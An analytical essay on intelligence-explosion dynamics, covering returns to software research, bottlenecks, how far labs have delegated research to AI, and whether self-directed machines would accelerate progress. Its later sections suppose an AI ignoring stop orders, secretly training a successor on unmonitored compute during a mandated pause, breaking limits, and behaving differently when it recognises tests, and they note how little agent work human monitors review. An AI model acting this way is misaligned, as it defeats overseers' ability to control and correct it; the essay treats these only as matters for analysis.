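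For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a fixed set of computers can do with it. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If β is 1, which is close to some estimates, the equation becomes:

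dA/dt = cA<sup>r</sup>

When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but it also doubles the number of automated researchers. If r is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a given time, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.2, they do 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.3, times as much, so the next doubling takes 2/2.3 = 0.87 times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, they do only 1.74 times as much, so the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

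In this table, the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 | Keeps slowing but never stops |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Continues at the same pace |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | Reaches the model's limit at about 7.7 |

The limit of 7.7 is the sum of 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on forever. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion.

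The value of r does not determine how fast progress is at the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. (The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the company could run 20 million automated researchers, though the group allows for an error of ten times either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

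Full automation could therefore begin with a burst of rapid progress even if r were below 1. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Suppose automation cut the first doubling to one month. At r = 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the one before, but ten would still take only 20 months, compared with 45 at the recent pace.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

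When r is above 1, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Many natural processes accelerate and then level off as they approach a limit, and a model can describe the early part well but still be wrong about the end. There must be a limit to how much useful work a given computer can do, so r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how far away that is.

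The equation also treats progress as smooth, as if each improvement immediately helped with the next. But a new system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it matters a great deal.

Suppose software starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. The first six levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and over 3 million. If a generation takes three months, the software reaches the last of these after 15 months, but its level is finite on every date. If it instead improves continuously under the same rule, its level reaches infinity after three months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

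Growth in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that repeatedly doubled the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But shrinking generations are not always enough. If they lasted a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the process would never reach infinity.

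Since any system takes time to train and test, Ord expects generation times to stop falling at some point. Growth could still be faster than exponential after that, as in the example with squares. A very fast transition therefore remains possible even without a true infinity.

### Estimates of r

The research group Epoch AI has its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test each proposed change, so there is a record of how much work they have done. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares the number of tests with gains in playing strength, converted into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

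Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. The middle estimate of r was above 1 for all four, but each estimate relied on only an average rate of improvement over several years. An earlier study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Returns to research therefore seem unusually high in software, though it is unclear whether they are high enough for progress to accelerate once machines do the research.

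Other researchers have mostly found higher values of r for AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, put r between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Tom Houlden later reached a central estimate of 1.2 from computer vision data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and stressed how poor the data were. The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

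| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

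Most of these ranges include 1, so they allow both acceleration and slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. The estimates also cover years when computing power grew rapidly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it isn't. If computing power stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than it has, and r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r.

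Tadepalli's calculation of r depends heavily on one uncertain number, the rate at which language models become more efficient. He estimates that their efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains some of this. If software alone accounted for a ninefold yearly gain, r would be about 2.6.

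Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. With these values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

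A λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones's model, like Tadepalli's, assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and β is lower, so that r stays at 1.39, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17, because r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

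The pace of progress also depends on how far software can improve. For the pace to increase tenfold in 17 months, software has to become about 360 times as efficient. If it could become only 100 times as efficient, progress would reach about six times today's pace and then stall. If there were no limit, the same curve would reach infinity about two months after the tenfold mark, which is a good reason not to trust it that far ahead.

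### Better researchers or just more of them

In the basic model, improving the software has the same effect as hiring more researchers of the same quality. Ord remarks that this describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The basic model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

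Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does for a given amount of computing, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose a project has ten equally long tasks that must be done in order, and AI does nine of them instantly. The project is then ten times faster, but further gains in efficiency make no difference because the tenth task still takes a person as long as before. If only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, sustained acceleration needs both kinds of return to be above 1.

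He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of METR's task lengths, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He attributes slightly less than half of the horizon's growth to software, and counts only that part.

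The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

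The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. It is based on 96 tasks that people could time and score, and on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which research question is worth a year's work is hard to score, and may remain hard to automate even when AI can do very long programming tasks. If so, the human share of the work would stop shrinking before it became small enough.

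### Whether computing power would run out

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. A company with a thousand times as many automated researchers but the same computers might just have a longer queue of experiments waiting to run.

Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If testing a new training method properly takes 1% as much computing as the largest training run, a company can run 100 experiments with the computing used for one such run, however efficient its software is. Better software reduces the computing needed for a given experiment, but it also allows more ambitious models, which need larger experiments. Extra researchers would soon have little to do. If small experiments of a fixed size are enough, however, every gain in efficiency lets the company run more of them.

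Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from AI companies, but their answer depended on which of these assumptions they made. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for this problem, because his model covers only the computing power that runs the automated researchers.

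People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that researchers can already use small models to predict how much larger ones will behave. They add that automated researchers might get better at this, choose their experiments more carefully, or find improvements by reasoning alone. These replies are plausible, but some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and nobody has shown to what extent better reasoning can replace large tests. Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

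Epoch AI raises a related doubt, noting that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try ideas that were previously impractical. If software progress depends on better hardware, the feedback loop will be much slower, because chip factories take years to build.

### Training runs and the outside world

Even with plenty of computing power, a large training run can take three months or more. If designing a new model takes six months and training it takes three, infinitely fast designers could only cut the cycle from nine months to three. Automated researchers could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. A long cycle also matters less if each generation is a much bigger improvement than the last. But bigger improvements require more good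 ideas, and those may be getting harder to find.

Systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own successful attempts, because a computer can quickly check which attempts work. Much of AI research is similar, since an automated researcher can change a program and measure whether it runs faster.

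In biology, however, somebody has to grow the cells or treat the patients. A superintelligence might choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would have to wait ten years to see a drug's ten-year effects, unless it had a very reliable substitute for the trial. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce a system that is far better than people at programming and mathematics but only somewhat better at medicine. Chalmers replies that a brilliant programmer could build another system with the missing ability, but this would not help much in medicine because the second system would lack those observations too.

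### How fast the effects would follow

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, might need years to change its procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if the software improves every month.

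They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The gap supports the doubt about Tadepalli's 96 tasks, since AI research includes both kinds.

Their argument about institutions is strongest for uses of AI that need many people's cooperation. It applies less well to the feedback loop, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without having to persuade a hospital or a regulator. Capabilities could then grow very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly.

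Slow institutions may also delay benefits more than harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Factories have to make the vaccine, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time, whereas the virus spreads by itself.

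## Whether self-direction would change the pace

The growth equation has no term for what a machine wants. Growth depends on machines that do research well and are kept working, and a company can keep them working by giving them instructions. AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of the models it runs on, working toward a goal that people had set.

Someone who expects volition to matter can answer that a machine with its own aims would not have to wait for people to pick the next problem, read the results or approve the next training run. If people became the slowest part of the process, a machine that could work without them would progress faster than one that could not.

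### How much time people take up

In Tadepalli's example, AI does nine of a project's ten tasks instantly and a person still does the tenth, so the project goes only ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would take 10, which people would spend choosing problems, checking results and granting permission.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out a similar limit in 1967 for computers that split a job between many processors. If people do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, then:

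speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| People's share of the work | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

While AI is ten times as fast as people, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 1% makes a project less than twice as fast. Once AI is instant, the same cut makes the project ten times as fast. Companies will therefore have more to gain from handing over the remaining decisions as their machines improve.

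But they can hand over those decisions without giving the machine a final goal. Setting a goal such as "build a better language model" takes a few seconds and only has to be done once. Smaller choices, such as which of six failed experiments to retry, take up the 10 days. A program could make those choices while still working towards the company's goal, so the time saved comes from operational autonomy.

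People can also reduce their share while staying in charge, if better tools let them do more per hour. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people used one of two Anthropic models to try to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others did in eight.

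Some of the delay has nothing to do with people. If 4 of the 10 remaining days were spent waiting for experiments to run, a machine that needed no people would still take 4 days, because it would have to queue for the same computers as everyone else. That is 25 times faster than the original 100 days but only 2.5 times faster than the version with people.

Anthropic's experience suggests that these other delays are large. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, but it did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If it was not, the research still took more than half the time it would have taken without AI.

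Nobody knows how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses about 3.5 times, since progress depends on computing power as well as labour. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times and disputes an Anthropic estimate that seems to imply about 40. If Anthropic's estimate is closer, freeing machines from human direction would add little speed unless they also got more computers or learned to manage with fewer experiments.

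### How much people had handed over by late 2026

Three measures published in autumn 2026 are easy to confuse. One is the share of a company's research that AI leads, another is how often AI finishes the tasks it is given, and the third is how well AI chooses experiments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, concerns the share of research that AI leads. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) gives the details. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task at the level just below full autonomy, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

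Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model assign the ratings. This is a reasonable way to cover so many tasks, but people should check a sample of the ratings before anyone relies on the exact percentage.

Anthropic has also automated much of the checking. IT之家 reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of them go to a person. At that rate, human review hardly slows the agents down, but people also see very little of what the agents do.

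OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models.

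OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. A company could hand over very few tasks and have its agents finish nearly all of them. OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably avoided the ones they thought hopeless. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention.

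*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments on eight problems typical of AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt at each problem.

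Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

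Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to beat a well-chosen combination of old ones.

### Choosing experiments and choosing aims

Every TasteVal problem came with a score to improve, so the model decided how to raise the score but not whether it was worth raising. *TastyBench*, an earlier proposal for measuring the same kind of judgement, likens this to the difference between choosing how to climb a mountain and choosing which one to climb.

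Hiding the score makes the task a little more like choosing an aim, because the model has to work out for itself what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this on four problems with Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts could see their scores. The model was still given a description of the problem and told that a hidden score existed.

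Models do less well when they have to judge what is worth studying:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' own estimated agreement was 77%.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
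- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

The last result doesn't fit neatly with the others, perhaps because it is easier to predict where a field is heading than to predict a good question within it. The gap may close. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

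A model that got full marks on all these tests would be an excellent judge of research problems, and companies could let it set their research agenda. But it would still not have chosen its own aim, because someone had already decided what the research in the tests was for. Similarly, a grant committee can pick the best proposals on malaria without having decided that malaria matters more than cancer.

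Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

### Who decides whether to go on

People also decide whether a company trains its next model. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Either way, the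 company chose when to start, even though Claude was leading about a quarter of its research.

The six-week pause may not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continued during the pause, so Anthropic could presumably start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

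Keeping new models out of research would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland reports these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
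|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it interrupts the feedback loop. Each new model starts contributing later, and so does every model it helps to build. People can therefore slow progress considerably by withholding permission for a new model to start contributing.

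These restrictions work only if the machines keep to them, and final goals could make the most difference here. A machine with a project of its own might use the waiting period to work on its successor in secret. It would need a lot of unmonitored computing power, which is hard to get now but may become easier. Machines can also break limits without having lasting goals, as OpenAI's agents may have done in July.

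### Why a self-directed machine might hold back

A machine that could ignore an order to stop could also ignore an order to improve itself. It might be more interested in something else. One of Szeider's agents, for example, chose to study ant colonies.

Even a machine that would benefit from being cleverer has to consider how long the improvement takes. Suppose a machine has 100 days of work left on a project and can double its speed by spending 20 days on improvement. If it does this once, it finishes in 20 + 50 = 70 days. A second round brings the total to 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 days. A third would bring it to 20 + 20 + 20 + 12.5 = 72.5 days, so the machine should stop after two. This assumes that every doubling takes equally long, as it does when r is 1. If the project had needed only 30 days, even one round would have delayed its completion.

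A machine might also have good reason to distrust its successor. Chalmers thought this could prevent an intelligence explosion, because machines might be clever enough to realise that creating successors was not in their interests. In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib developed the argument, pointing out that an improved AI threatens the original much as AI smarter than people threatens people.

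Anthropic has warned that if each model builds the next without people, rare faults in the models' goals could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood" (quoted by The Decoder). A machine that cared about its own goals would face the same problem, since it would have to make sure that a more capable system shared them.

Suppose the machine expects to achieve 60% of what it wants with its present abilities. A successor would achieve 95% if it had the same goals, and none of it otherwise. Building the successor is then worth the risk only if the chance that it shares the machine's goals is more than 60/95, or about 63%. If a rival is about to build something stronger, and the machine can expect only 20% by doing nothing, that chance only has to be more than 20/95, or about 21%. Competition could push cautious machines into taking risks, as it does with companies.

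Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a mathematical version of the problem in 2013. They considered a machine that acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. To hand over to a successor that uses the same rules of proof, the machine would have to prove that everything those rules prove is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself. The machine could fully trust only a successor with weaker rules, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

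Current AI systems don't act on proofs, and engineers decide whether to trust a model by testing it. A machine could test its successor too, but a test that catches a fault in a weak system might miss the same fault in a strong one, particularly if the strong system recognises that it is being tested.

These worries apply only to a machine with goals to protect. A program without final goals loses nothing whatever goals the next model has, and will build that model when someone asks. A machine with a will of its own could therefore improve itself more slowly than it would have under human orders.

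### Why it might improve itself anyway

The usual answer is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced machines to seek it. Gallow objects that something useful may still not be worth pursuing. This objection applies to the 30-day project, but less to a goal with no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because improvements would keep helping for as long as the machine runs.

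A machine that distrusted its successors could still get more done by running on more computers or by making its existing software more efficient, without training a new mind. AlphaEvolve's faster calculation was an improvement of this kind. Copies could disagree with one another, and some software changes have unexpected effects, but both put the machine's goals at much less risk than a new training run would. The machine could also work on the alignment problem first and build a successor once it had solved it.

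The number of such machines also matters. If nine machines hold back and a tenth doesn't, the tenth sets the pace unless the others can stop it. If a model refused to help with research, people might also switch to a more obedient one. A reluctant machine would slow progress only if it was far ahead of its rivals or if most of them were reluctant for the same reason. Such shared reluctance is possible if companies train their models in similar ways.

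### How far step 4 depends on step 3

Step 4 is the claim that a machine that directs itself will improve itself and soon become superintelligent. Whether it improves itself depends on its goals, and step 3 is only the claim that it has some. A machine devoted to a short project, or very worried about its successors, might do little to improve itself. Anyone who argues from volition to self-improvement must also assume that the machine's goals are open-ended, or that at least one machine's are.

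How soon superintelligence arrives depends much less on step 3 than on how good machines are at research, how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much computing power there is and how much of the work still waits for people. Companies can reduce that waiting by delegating more decisions to machines, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures suggest that they are doing so quickly. A very fast rise to superintelligence could still happen because people wanted it, even if machines never came to want anything.

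Step 3 matters most if people change their minds. When Anthropic postponed its training run, nothing in the company's computers had a stake in the run starting on time. A machine with a long project of its own might have such a stake, and the length of a delay would then depend partly on whether the company could enforce it.
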